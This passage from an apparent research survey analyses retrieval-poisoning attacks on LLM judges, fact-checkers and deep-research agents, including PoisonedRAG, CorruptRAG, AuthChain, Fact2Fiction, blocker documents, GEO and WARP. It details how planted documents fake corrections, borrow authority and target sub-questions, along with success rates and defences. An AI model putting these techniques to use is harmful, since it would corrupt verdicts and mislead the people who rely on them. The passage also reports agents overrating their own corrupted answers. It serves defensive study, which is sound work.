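The planted share of what the model reads matters much more. Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted texts among the five that the model received for Natural Questions. A single planted text was enough to make the model give the wrong answer 48% of the time. The rate rose to 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five, so the attack becomes reliable once planted texts are the majority.

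The attack is also hard to notice, because a developer who tested a poisoned judge on an ordinary benchmark would see normal scores. On 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted text for only 0.3%, and none of the answers changed.

The simple defences that Zou and colleagues tried did not stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate by only 6 to 12 percentage points when the attacker did not know the retriever. Perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text looks to a language model, could not separate planted texts from clean ones because GPT-4 had written the false passages in normal prose. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing because each planted text was worded differently.

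Retrieving more texts was a better defense. With 50 texts instead of five, clean texts outnumbered planted ones by about nine to one, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That still leaves many wrong answers, and the attacker can respond by planting more texts.

Self-RAG and CRAG are more elaborate systems that assess retrieved texts before using them, but the attack still succeeded against them 73% to 87% of the time. They check mainly for relevance, and a planted text is highly relevant.

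### When one document is enough

Planting five texts per question takes more effort than planting one and is easier to notice. But an attacker who plants only one can't crowd out the clean texts, so the model has to believe the planted text over them. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to a single text, its success rate with the retriever unknown was between 52% and 83%.

The CorruptRAG attack is designed to counter the clean texts retrieved alongside the planted one. The planted text mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and says that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. The clean texts then seem to confirm the planted one, since they give the answer it describes as old. CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across three datasets and four GPT models. On Natural Questions, a defence that supplied the model with additional correct knowledge cut the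 success rate of single-text PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but that of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%.

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), relies on completeness and authority. It writes one passage that covers every element of the question and how the elements connect, whereas each clean text may cover only some of them. It then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. Its average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

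A separate experiment in *One Shot Dominance* shows how much the borrowed authority contributes. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and planted real documents in which the answer had been changed. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, the altered ones misled GPT-4o 2.5% of the time. Adding the signs of authority raised this to 46.1%. The institutions had not endorsed these documents, so a judge could have caught the deception by checking with them, but the systems tested did not check.

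Two attacks from 2026 present the supposed update as a story. The planted text in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and attributes the new answer to a list of authorities. The attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. These figures should be read with caution because the Natural Questions corpus held only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, which almost guaranteed retrieval. The experiment therefore mainly tests persuasion.

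Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, tested their attack on the full corpora of millions of texts. The attacker first queries the target system to find which kinds of sources it favors and which gaps in the evidence its answers mention. The attacker then plants a document that presents the true answer as the historical record and adds a dated correction that fills one of those gaps. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but only 40% on MS-MARCO, where CorruptRAG reached 60%.

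Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, aimed at models that reason step by step before they answer. The planted document imitates the way the target model reasons, moving from one piece of evidence to the next until it reaches the wrong conclusion. The attacker watches how the model responds and revises the document up to three times. The overall success rate is the product of the two conditions:

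$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{ASR}_r \times \mathrm{ASR}_g$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_r$ is the share of planted documents that the retriever returns and $\mathrm{ASR}_g$ is the share of those that mislead the model. For Qwen3 on MS-MARCO, that is 91% × 78% ≈ 71%. Before any revision it was 76% × 52.6% ≈ 40%, so most of the improvement came from persuasion. Across the three datasets, final success was 71% to 80% on Qwen3 and 52% to 71% on GLM4.5.

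The same study compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason. Planted instructions to ignore the context and give a certain answer succeeded 65% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the reasoning model. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 58% of the time on the ordinary model and 51% on the reasoning model. In this comparison, reasoning helped much more against planted instructions than against planted evidence.

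Unlike these attacks, *CamoDocs* plants ten documents per question. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed it to get past filters, after noticing that the earlier attacks are vulnerable to filtering because their texts contain the question. A filter that removed texts closely matching the question's wording cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG to below 12%.

CamoDocs leaves the question out of its planted documents, mixes false passages with harmless ones, and swaps words so that the documents don't cluster together. Across seven defences on HotpotQA, its attack success rate averaged 61.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was much weaker on the other datasets, averaging about 25% on MS-MARCO with Qwen3-8B.

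The filter on question wording would probably work poorly for a judge. Ordinary pages rarely repeat a user's question, but an honest page about the extract may well state, almost word for word, the claim that the judge is checking.

The attacks are hard to rank by strength because their results depend heavily on the set-up. CorruptRAG's success rates of 84% to 98% came from tests on GPT models. In the ToxicRAG experiments, which used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, CorruptRAG's two versions succeeded between 28% and 77% of the time. Even the lower rates are bad for a judge, because they come from planting just one document per question.

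A planted document that poses as an update is especially hard for an outcome judge to handle, because the judge has to let new evidence replace old. If a safety notice withdraws an earlier approval, for example, the judge should follow the notice. A judge that distrusted every document claiming to supersede earlier ones would miss real corrections, so it has to find out whether the reported change took place.

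### Blocker documents

An attacker may only need to stop the system from answering, not make it believe something false. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced blocker documents, which are retrieved for a particular question and lead the system to decline to answer, as if it lacked the information or the answer were unsafe. Zhao and colleagues describe this as denial of service. A blocker document must still be retrieved to work, just like a document that plants a false answer.

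The effect on a judge's score depends on how the scoring rule treats claims the judge could not settle. The adviser scored 3/4, with only the liver claim unsupported. If unsettled claims count as unsupported, a competitor can lower the score to 2/4 by blocking the claim about knee pain. If the rule leaves unsettled claims out, the manufacturer can block the liver claim instead. The three remaining claims all pass, so the score rises to 3/3 without the manufacturer having to convince the judge that the extract is safe.

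A manufacturer can also delay a bad verdict indefinitely if it can repeatedly get an outcome judge to answer "too early to tell." Developers would therefore benefit from tracking how often a judge declines to give a verdict, and on which subjects.

### What the attacker needs

In all these attacks, the attacker can add text to the corpus but cannot change the documents already there. The attacks differ in what else they require.

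| Attack | Planted documents per question | What the attacker must know | Contact with the target system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 5 | The question | None |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 5 | The question and the retriever's parameters | None |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | The question and the correct answer | None, or one query to learn the correct answer |
| AuthChain | 1 | The question | None |
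| ToxicRAG | 1 | The question | None |
| Logic Hijacking | 1 | The question | Six queries before planting and one after |
| AdversarialCoT | 1, revised up to three times | The question | Sees the answers, the reasoning and the retrieved documents |
| CamoDocs | 10 | The question and the correct answer | None |

An outsider usually can't query a judge that a company runs privately to train its models. That would rule out Logic Hijacking and AdversarialCoT in their published form, since both begin by querying the target. The other attacks need no contact with the system.

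The main objection to this research is that it assumes the attacker has two large advantages, write access to the corpus and knowledge of the question.

The objection is strong when it comes to write access. The researchers put the planted text directly into the collection that the retriever searches, with no editor or spam filter to screen it. Lu and colleagues state that they did not examine whether a real system would allow this. Zou and colleagues point to Wikipedia and cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. That estimate comes from a study of poisoned training data, and an edit also has to survive until the judge searches.

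How an attacker gets a planted document retrieved depends on the corpus. If a judge searches only a regulator's own safety notices, the attacker probably needs an insider. If it searches the web, anyone can publish a page, but a search engine still has to index it and rank it near the top. None of these experiments tested that step, so they don't show how hard it is on live websites.

The need to know the question is less of an obstacle, because the manufacturer of the extract can easily guess that a judge will ask about the liver, even without knowing the exact wording. Rewording the question reduced PoisonedRAG's success only modestly, as the table above shows, and AuthChain lost at most 6 points on any model and dataset.

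A judge that chooses its own searches is harder to attack. Zou and colleagues also attacked an agent that wrote its own queries and could search several times. The attack's success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. These rates are still high, but the drop is much larger than the drop from rewording. Fact-checkers that split an answer into claims may gain the same protection, but this needs testing on those systems.

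In other ways, the experiments probably make the attacker's job harder than it would be in practice. Their questions have well-established answers, which the clean corpus usually contains and the model can often give without retrieval. This helped keep GPT-4o's error rate to 2.5% in the test with altered documents and no signs of authority. For a new herbal extract, the model may have learned nothing in training and the corpus may hold no independent page, so a planted trial report would have little to compete with. The manufacturer would also have time to plant the report, because months pass between the advice and an outcome judge's search.

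## Does checking a claim in parts, with repeated searches, protect a judge?

Many fact-checking systems break a claim into sub-questions, search separately for each one, and combine the answers into a verdict. This goes further than FActScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each claim once. For the claim that the herbal extract does not harm the liver, the sub-questions might be who ran the safety trials, how long they lasted, and whether any regulator has received reports of liver damage.

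Splitting a claim into sub-questions should make an attacker's job harder. A text written to match the whole claim may rank poorly when the judge searches for a sub-question. If the text is retrieved anyway and corrupts one sub-answer, uncorrupted answers to the other sub-questions can expose it.

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how checking a claim in parts can protect a judge, using the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker who targets the whole claim, as PoisonedRAG does, would plant texts in which friends of the actor confirm that he wrote the letter. But a fact-checker that splits the claim also searches for who first published the letter. The planted texts don't address that question, so the search returns clean documents, which trace the story to Scoopertino, a website of satirical Apple news. The fact-checker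 can then reject the claim, even if planted texts have corrupted some of its answers to the other questions.

Splitting a claim can protect a judge well when an attacker has to corrupt several sub-answers and the chances of success are independent. With three sub-answers and a 60% chance on each, the attack would succeed only 22% of the time. But an attacker who expects the splitting can plant texts for every sub-question and make the false answers support each other. And if the verdict depends mostly on one sub-answer, as in the Connery case, the attacker can concentrate on that one.

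### An attack on the sub-questions

Fact2Fiction, built by He and colleagues, is an attack of this kind. It comes closest to testing a retrieval-based judge directly, because its targets search for evidence and then give verdicts on claims. The attacker can't see inside the fact-checker but can submit the claim in advance and get back a verdict with a written justification.

A language model then plans the attack. It splits the claim into up to ten sub-questions, much as the fact-checker would, and guesses the search queries for each. It chooses false answers that agree with each other and contradict the reasons in the justification. It also rates how much each sub-question mattered to the original verdict, and divides the planted texts accordingly. If the attacker can plant $m$ texts and sub-question $k$ has importance $w_k$, that sub-question gets

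$$m_k = m \cdot \frac{w_k}{\sum_s w_s}$$

texts, rounded to a whole number. With eight texts and three sub-questions rated 10, 4 and 2, the split is 5, 2 and 1. Another model writes the texts, which contain at most 30 words of false evidence each and open with one of the guessed queries.

The researchers attacked two fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple system that searches with the whole claim. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini. InFact, which won a fact-checking competition in 2024, writes its sub-questions at the start. DEFAME plans its next searches based on what it has found so far.

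The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims labelled by professional fact-checkers. Each claim has its own set of documents gathered through Google Search. For each system, He and colleagues kept only the claims it had judged correctly before the attack, which left 265 to 274 claims per system. An attack counted as successful only if it turned "supported" into "refuted" or the reverse.

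Each claim had about 823 clean documents on average, so a poison rate of 1% means about eight planted texts. This rate is thousands of times higher than in the PoisonedRAG experiments, mainly because the corpora are much smaller. The number of planted texts per target is similar.

| Target | Attack | Success at 1% (%) | At 2% | At 4% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system | PoisonedRAG | 42.4 | 49.4 | 54.7 | 57.4 |
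| Simple system | Fact2Fiction | 43.4 | 53.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8 | 43.1 | 42.3 | 45.3 |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 59.9 |

Splitting a claim into parts does protect a judge against attacks that don't account for the splitting. At a poison rate of 1%, PoisonedRAG succeeded 7 to 9 points less often against DEFAME and InFact, which split claims, than against the simple system. At 8%, it succeeded 12 to 15 points less often. But Fact2Fiction at 1% worked about as well on DEFAME and InFact as on the simple system. It also needed far fewer planted texts than PoisonedRAG, which needed a poison rate of 16% to match Fact2Fiction's results at 2% on DEFAME and 1% on InFact.

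Splitting claims looks slightly better if every wrong verdict is counted, including "not enough evidence". By that measure, Fact2Fiction at a poison rate of 1% made the simple system fail on 68.3% of claims, InFact on 65.3% and DEFAME on 55.8%. Splitting was also much more useful against planted instructions that told the model which verdict to give. At a poison rate of 8%, these instructions worked 40.0% of the time on the simple system, 21.2% on DEFAME and 13.9% on InFact.

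He and colleagues also measured what share of the retrieved evidence was planted. On DEFAME at 1%, this share was about 65% for both attacks, yet Fact2Fiction succeeded 9 points more often, so its texts must have been more persuasive. The InFact result is more worrying because 46.0% of verdicts flipped at 1% even though only 25.4% of the retrieved evidence was planted. Keeping out most planted texts may not be enough if the few that get in answer the sub-question that decides the verdict. At 8%, the planted share reached 95.1% on DEFAME and 82.7% on InFact, which left very little honest evidence for cross-checking.

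### What the attack depends on

The researchers removed parts of Fact2Fiction one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the attack success rate of each version.

| Version of the attack | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 59.9 |
| False answers written without the justification | 40.9 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
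| Texts spread evenly over the sub-questions | 34.6 | 59.6 | 33.6 | 56.9 |
| Texts open with the whole claim, not a guessed query | 39.4 | 49.4 | 43.4 | 47.8 |

When the attacker has only about eight texts for up to ten sub-questions, the choice of which sub-questions to target matters most. At 8%, the attacker has about 66 texts, enough to cover every sub-question, and guessing the queries becomes more important. Without the guessed queries, Fact2Fiction did only slightly better on InFact than PoisonedRAG, at 47.8% compared with 45.3%.

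A judge could therefore try to make its searches hard to predict. Rewording the claim is a weak way to do this, probably because it leads to much the same sub-questions. At a poison rate of 1%, rewording lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate to 39.4% on both systems. Varying the sub-questions might work better, but He and colleagues did not test this.

They also tried a filter based on clustering. Texts planted for the same purpose tend to have similar embeddings, so the filter sorts the results of each search into two groups and removes the denser one. At 1%, this cut Fact2Fiction's success rate from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell further, to 10.0% on DEFAME and 13.9% on InFact, because its texts are more alike.

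A filter prevented about two-fifths of the flipped verdicts, so it seems too harsh for He and colleagues to call current defences ineffective against their attack. Still, both systems gave some kind of wrong verdict on 47% of claims with the filter on. Perplexity did not help identify planted texts, since their scores fell in largely the same range as those of clean texts.

Changing the model inside the fact-checker helped about as much as the filter. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, Fact2Fiction's success was about 25% at 1% and about 46% at 8%. A better model also helps the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the attack and GPT-4o-mini still ran DEFAME, success rose to 50.9% at 1% and 70.6% at 8%. All of these models are old now, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current judge would perform. The advantage of targeting the sub-questions is more likely to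 carry over, since it appeared with every model tested.

### Should a judge publish its reasons?

An attacker can learn from a justification which evidence the verdict rests on. One of the claims was that a food bill in New Zealand bans gardening. The fact-checker rejected it because the bill leaves people free to grow food for themselves. An attacker who reads this knows that repeating the claim won't achieve much, but that a text about burdensome registration rules for home growers would challenge the reason for the verdict.

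The ablations give a rough estimate of how much publishing the justification helps an attacker. At a poison rate of 1%, using the justification to choose the false answers added 1.5 to 2.6 points to the attack's success, and using it to allocate the texts added 7.8 to 12.4 points. The second gain shrank to 3 or 4 points at a poison rate of 8%. Each test removed only one use of the justification, so the total effect of publishing it could be larger. However, an attacker without access to the justification could run a similar fact-checker and read its reasons instead.

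He and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and transparency is considerably valuable. If the judge's verdict on the liver rests on a trial that nobody can trace, a reviewer can discover this quickly by reading the judge's reasons, but not by seeing only a score of 0.8.

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether search agents that had accepted a planted claim later corrected themselves. They couldn't tell for GPT-5.6-sol, because its records contained searches and final answers but no reasoning in between.

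A model's rating of its own answer is a poor substitute for outside review. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), models rated the credibility of their own answers to product questions after planted pages had corrupted those answers. Their average rating was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate model that saw only the question and the answer rated the same answers 0.30 on average.

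The best compromise is probably to always record the judge's reasons but limit who can read them and when. A developer who uses a judge for training can show its justifications to auditors without publishing them. A public fact-checker has less choice, because readers need the reasons to assess the verdict. But a published justification helps an attacker only if the system checks the same claim, or a very similar one, again. Early publication is therefore riskier for an outcome judge that rechecks a claim every few months than for a judge that checks each claim once.

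### One false article among thousands

A judge with unlimited searches could also protect itself by comparing a suspicious page with others. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether models do this. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions whose answers the articles support. To make sure that models had to search, they dropped every question that GPT-5 could answer from memory in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

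Each model could use the search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial condition, the first search returned one false article at the top of its results. All the truthful articles remained available.

One question is about the maximum fine under a fictional law on AI agents. At least four articles give it as $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million and claims that the lower figure comes from an earlier draft. CorruptRAG uses the same trick when it calls the right answer outdated. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave its figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still chose the false figure.

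Across all questions, the false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model made barely more tool calls than before, an average of 6.61 instead of 6.45, and its stated confidence stayed high. People who used the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it.

The comparison with people is rough, because they answered only 50 questions from a single world. It mainly shows that careful readers could find the right answers. GPT-5 also did poorly on the task to begin with, missing a third of the questions when nobody had planted anything.

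The experiment may understate how well a real judge would do. It was set in a fictional world, so the models couldn't use background knowledge to recognise false claims. All the models received the same short prompt, which told them to be sceptical and compare sources but not how to do so. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

### Do newer models search more carefully?

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a similar test with newer models. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent must work out an answer that no single truthful document states. For example, it must combine certificate lists with delivery records to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary that names the wrong supplier.

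| Test | Model | Accuracy without the false document (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Web | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Synthetic Web | o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| Synthetic Web | o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Synthetic Web | GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| DRNoise | GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |
| DRNoise | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| DRNoise | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| DRNoise | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |

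The newer models were much better at finding the answer in clean documents, but one false document still misled them most of the time.

GPT-5.4's search records help explain why. The model found at least one truthful record in every task, but the false summary reduced its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5. It retrieved a complete chain of records in 16% of tasks, down from 45%. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false summary, it answered 91% of the tasks correctly. So GPT-5.4 could usually weigh the evidence when it had all the records, but it often stopped searching too early.

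*DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model of this behaviour. In its simplest case, an agent has to complete $m$ steps to refute a false page. Before each step, it stops with probability $s$ and accepts the false answer. The probability that the false page wins is then

$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of four steps, the false page wins 59% of the time, and if that chance falls to 10%, it wins 34% of the time. Allowing more searches makes no difference here, because the agent chooses when to stop. A developer would do better to control when a judge may stop than to raise its search limit.

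Instructions can partly protect a judge. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false summary from 12% to 28% in one set of runs. Telling it specifically to check summaries against the underlying records raised accuracy to 64–67%. The researchers wrote the specific guidance knowing what the attack looked like, so these results probably overstate what a developer could achieve against an unknown attack.

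A fixed list of sub-questions can also stop a judge from finishing too early, because the judge has to search for every item before giving a verdict. This would help against a single false summary, but less against Fact2Fiction, which plants something for the judge to find at each step.

### Why some models resist

Chen and colleagues report much better results for some models. They tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, with planted search results that promoted a particular product or service. The attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

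The models that resisted the attack did not search more than the others. The attack succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini, which made 1.4 searches per question, and 9.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which made 4.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also resisted the attack, made 2.3 searches per question and often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated. Chen and colleagues suspect that the GPT models relied on what they already knew.

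Established medical or legal knowledge gives a model a reason to doubt an unfamiliar brand. This may be why GPT-5.4-mini did so well here while the larger GPT-5.4 did so badly on DRNoise, where prior knowledge is useless. The DRNoise results are probably the better guide to how a judge would handle claims about a new extract.

Planted sources are also most effective when they look different from each other. In the tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that appeared to agree independently, and 77% with three. Repeating one institutional source made no clear difference. An attacker who expects a judge to cross-check will therefore want to plant several kinds of page, such as a news report, an institutional page and a forum post.

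A page's position in the results had no significant effect in these tests. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same for deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the misleading documents were near the top of the results and in 64.5% when they were near the bottom. The presence of the false article in the Synthetic Web test may therefore have mattered more than its top position, although position could have a larger effect when a model has to choose which pages to open.

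### Checking without correcting

The clearest evidence for repeated searching comes from Bi and colleagues, who tested some of the newest models in this literature. They planted pages promoting fictional brands and measured how often an agent that had seen such a brand then recommended it. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B did this less often when they could search repeatedly and choose which pages to read than when they received the results of a single search.

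The planted pages still often misled the agents. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the fictional brand in 29.7% of cases when the pages only praised it, and in 51.6% when they also included ratings, certificates and reports. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 33.3% and 46.8%. Kimi K3's rate stayed between 32% and 38% whatever the pages contained.

A prompt that warned the agents about unreliable pages made them check more but did not always make them change their minds. Across ten models, the agents found independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of cases with the warning, up from about 2% without it. This share was the same for weak and strong planted pages, but the agents recommended the brand in 28.6% of cases with the weakest pages and 38.6% with the strongest. For GPT-5.6-sol, the warning made almost no difference.

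Zhu and colleagues found that a single misleading document raised the share of research reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. They then had a second agent check each finished report by searching for evidence on each claim and correcting the report. This reduced the number of false conclusions but did not eliminate them. The second agent searched the same collection, which still contained the misleading documents, so it could find the same false evidence again.

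Zhu and colleagues kept only the misleading documents that all five models with search access recognised as misleading when they examined each one separately. Because of this selection, the result isn't a measured success rate, but it suggests that models can catch a falsehood in a narrow check and then overlook it during a long investigation. This is encouraging for a judge that takes one small claim at a time, because its work is closer to the narrow check.

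### When planted text changes the questions

Splitting a claim creates a new weakness if the judge chooses its later sub-questions after reading the first results, as DEFAME does, because a planted page can then influence what the judge asks. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that compare products. Planted pages that contained no instructions and merely introduced a fictitious measure of quality made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. The maker of the extract could do the same with an invented "absorption score" that only its own product has.

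Tying the agents' searches to the original question did not stop this attack. A stricter solution would be to write all the sub-questions before the first search, as InFact does, so that planted pages can't add new ones. But the judge couldn't then follow up on something unexpected, such as a product recall. A reasonable compromise would be to let the judge add questions but never drop the original ones.

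An attacker can also try to make the sub-answers contradict each other. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an attacking model improve its planted documents by observing how search agents reacted to them. Even when the documents did not convince the agents, they often left the agents unable to answer. Warning the agents about known tricks helped only partly. Under a strict rule like VeriScore's, one disputed sub-question could be enough to make a true claim fail.

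Cross-checking also helps little when the planted document is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, planted factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was researching. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. The extract's manufacturer could use a genuine trial that found no liver damage at a tenth of the recommended dose. A judge that checks only whether trials found liver damage would accept it, but might notice the problem if it also checked the dose.

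## How easily can outsiders change what a judge finds on the open web?

Before a judge that searches the open web can find a false safety report about the herbal extract, the manufacturer has to publish the report, get it indexed by a search engine and have it rank high enough to be retrieved. The poisoning experiments skipped these steps. Even then, the judge may miss the relevant part, because many judges see only a short snippet of each page.

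This makes an attack slower and less certain than it looks in the laboratory. But on the open web, unlike in a closed collection, attackers can run the searches a judge is likely to run, see which pages come up, and keep trying until a planted page is among them.

### Routes into the search results

The oldest method is to manipulate search rankings. Businesses have long paid for search engine optimisation (SEO), the shaping of pages and the links between them to rank higher. A new website usually ranks poorly, so some companies place their promotion on a site that already ranks well, which is called parasite SEO. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes companies using AI and bought accounts to do this on Reddit, where users had seen posts rank highly on Google within minutes. In the Synthetic Web test, one false article at the top of the results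 was enough to mislead GPT-5, but a top position is hard to get. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites an estimate that the conventional SEO industry is worth more than $80 billion a year.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI search tools will retrieve, summarise and cite them. Early research summarised by Zhang and colleagues found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics affect whether a page appears in AI-written answers. Wan and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding scientific references did not make a paragraph more convincing. Both results may be right, because a system can cite a page without adopting its conclusion.

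Recent pages also seem to have an advantage. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that on time-sensitive questions, the frequency of cited pages roughly halved with every additional 39 days of age. At that rate, a safety notice published six months ago would appear about 4% as often as a new page. This is a correlation, and it may partly arise because time-sensitive questions are mostly about recent events. Still, the manufacturer could probably gain something by republishing its claims every month.

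An attacker can also exploit a data void, which is a topic that little has been written about. The manufacturer doesn't need to outrank the medical journals if none of them has written about the extract. It could even coin a brand name, so that for a while the only pages containing that name would be its own.

The last route is to add text to a page that AI systems read, such as a busy Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article. The search engine already ranks the page well, so the attacker only needs the added text to stay there. Anyone who can post online can use any of these routes, and that could include a policy with web access.

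### A made-up concept on live search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how ordinary posts can affect ten live AI search tools. Four serve mainly the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity), and six serve mainly the Chinese-language web (Doubao, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, Wenxin and Yuanbao).

The researchers asked each tool 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations, depending on the tool. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms connected to frequently cited sites. Both steps were easy or moderately difficult on 15 of them. Reddit was harder because its communities require a record of well-received contributions and often delete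 posts.

In April 2026, the researchers posted articles on three topics across nine platforms that the tools often cited. The topics were an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented keyboard. Each article contained made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. They then queried all ten tools every day for a week.

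| Topic | Tools that cited an article (of 10) | Answers citing an article (%) | Answers containing a marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Junior programmers | 3 | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 36.4 | 4.7 |

The percentages in the table count only answers from the day a tool first cited an article on that topic. Over the whole week and all three topics, the tools cited an article in 17.5% of 1,004 answers and repeated a marker in 7.5%.

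Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that the other topics "mostly didn't land", which is fair for the main experiment. But Liu and colleagues then published just three posts on each of ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show, and nine of the ten produced at least one citation or marker within a week. The tools cited the posts in 32.4% of 2,100 answers, although DeepSeek never did.

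The programmer question probably did badly because people had already written so much about it. The keyboard's poor result is harder to explain, since the product was just as fictional as the engineering concept. It may have done badly because the questions asked for comparisons and buying advice, which would bring in pages about real keyboards. A judge checking the extract would search for the product by name, so the judge's case looks more like that of the invented concept. However, the researchers excluded health topics for ethical reasons, and search tools may be stricter about those. They also measured whether the posts appeared in answers, not whether the answers convinced anyone.

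The choice of platform mattered greatly. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers posted one article on a platform the tools often cited and a matching article on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared earlier in every case. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts before a tool picked anything up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citation within a week. On a good platform, citations grew more slowly than the number of posts. On the Chinese site Sohu, a topic with 20 articles received 128 citations, about five times the 24 for a topic with one article. Each number of articles was tested on a different topic, so volume may not explain the whole difference.

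The tools also differed in how quickly they cited the invented concept. Doubao did so on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days, still well within the months that an outcome judge may wait. The researchers deleted all their articles after day 11, but Doubao was still citing the deleted concept pages on day 15, when the test ended. A manufacturer could therefore delete a page before a human reviewer looks for it, while some tools continue to use it. Saving a copy of every page used for a verdict would let the reviewer read it even after it is deleted.

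Companies already sell this service. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers that offered GEO or related marketing, and paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the provider published 13 posts on five platforms from accounts with existing histories. Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers within another hour. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

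### WARP: adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

Zhang and colleagues developed WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), an attack that uses existing pages to target deep research agents. These agents write their own search queries, which vary from run to run, so an attacker can't predict them exactly. But different queries often lead to the same pages, and WARP relies on this overlap.

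The researchers ran 176 questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini. The questions formed 11 clusters, each with differently worded questions on one topic, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract or where to find the best Mexican food near Austin. For each page $u$, the recurrence is the share of a cluster's questions for which the agent retrieves that page:

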